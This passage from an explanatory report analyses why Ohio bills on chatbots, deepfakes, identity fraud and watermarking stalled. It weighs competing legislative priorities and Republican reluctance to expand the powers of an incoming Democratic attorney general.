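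Competition for attention explains at most a small part of why the bills stalled, since a committee needs only a few minutes to vote on a bill it has already heard five times. The negotiations probably did take up time that leaders might have spent on chatbots or deepfakes. Lawmakers also notice voters angry about electricity costs more readily than voters worried about a loophole in the identity fraud law.

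The election may have created another obstacle, though no leader has mentioned it. Democrat John Kulewicz will become attorney general in January, and Republicans have already passed a bill to restrict the office, according to *Republicans pass bill on authority of Ohio attorney general* (Kasler, 2026). HB 524, HB 628, HB 813 and the watermark rules in SB 163 would all give the office new powers. Republicans who had just voted to limit Kulewicz's authority might not want to expand it in the same month.

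This cannot explain why the bills stalled before November, when the attorney general was Dave Yost, a Republican who supported HB 185. It also doesn't apply to the new crimes in SB 163, which county prosecutors could enforce. The House could keep those crimes, delete the attorney general's new powers and send the bill back to the Senate for one more vote.
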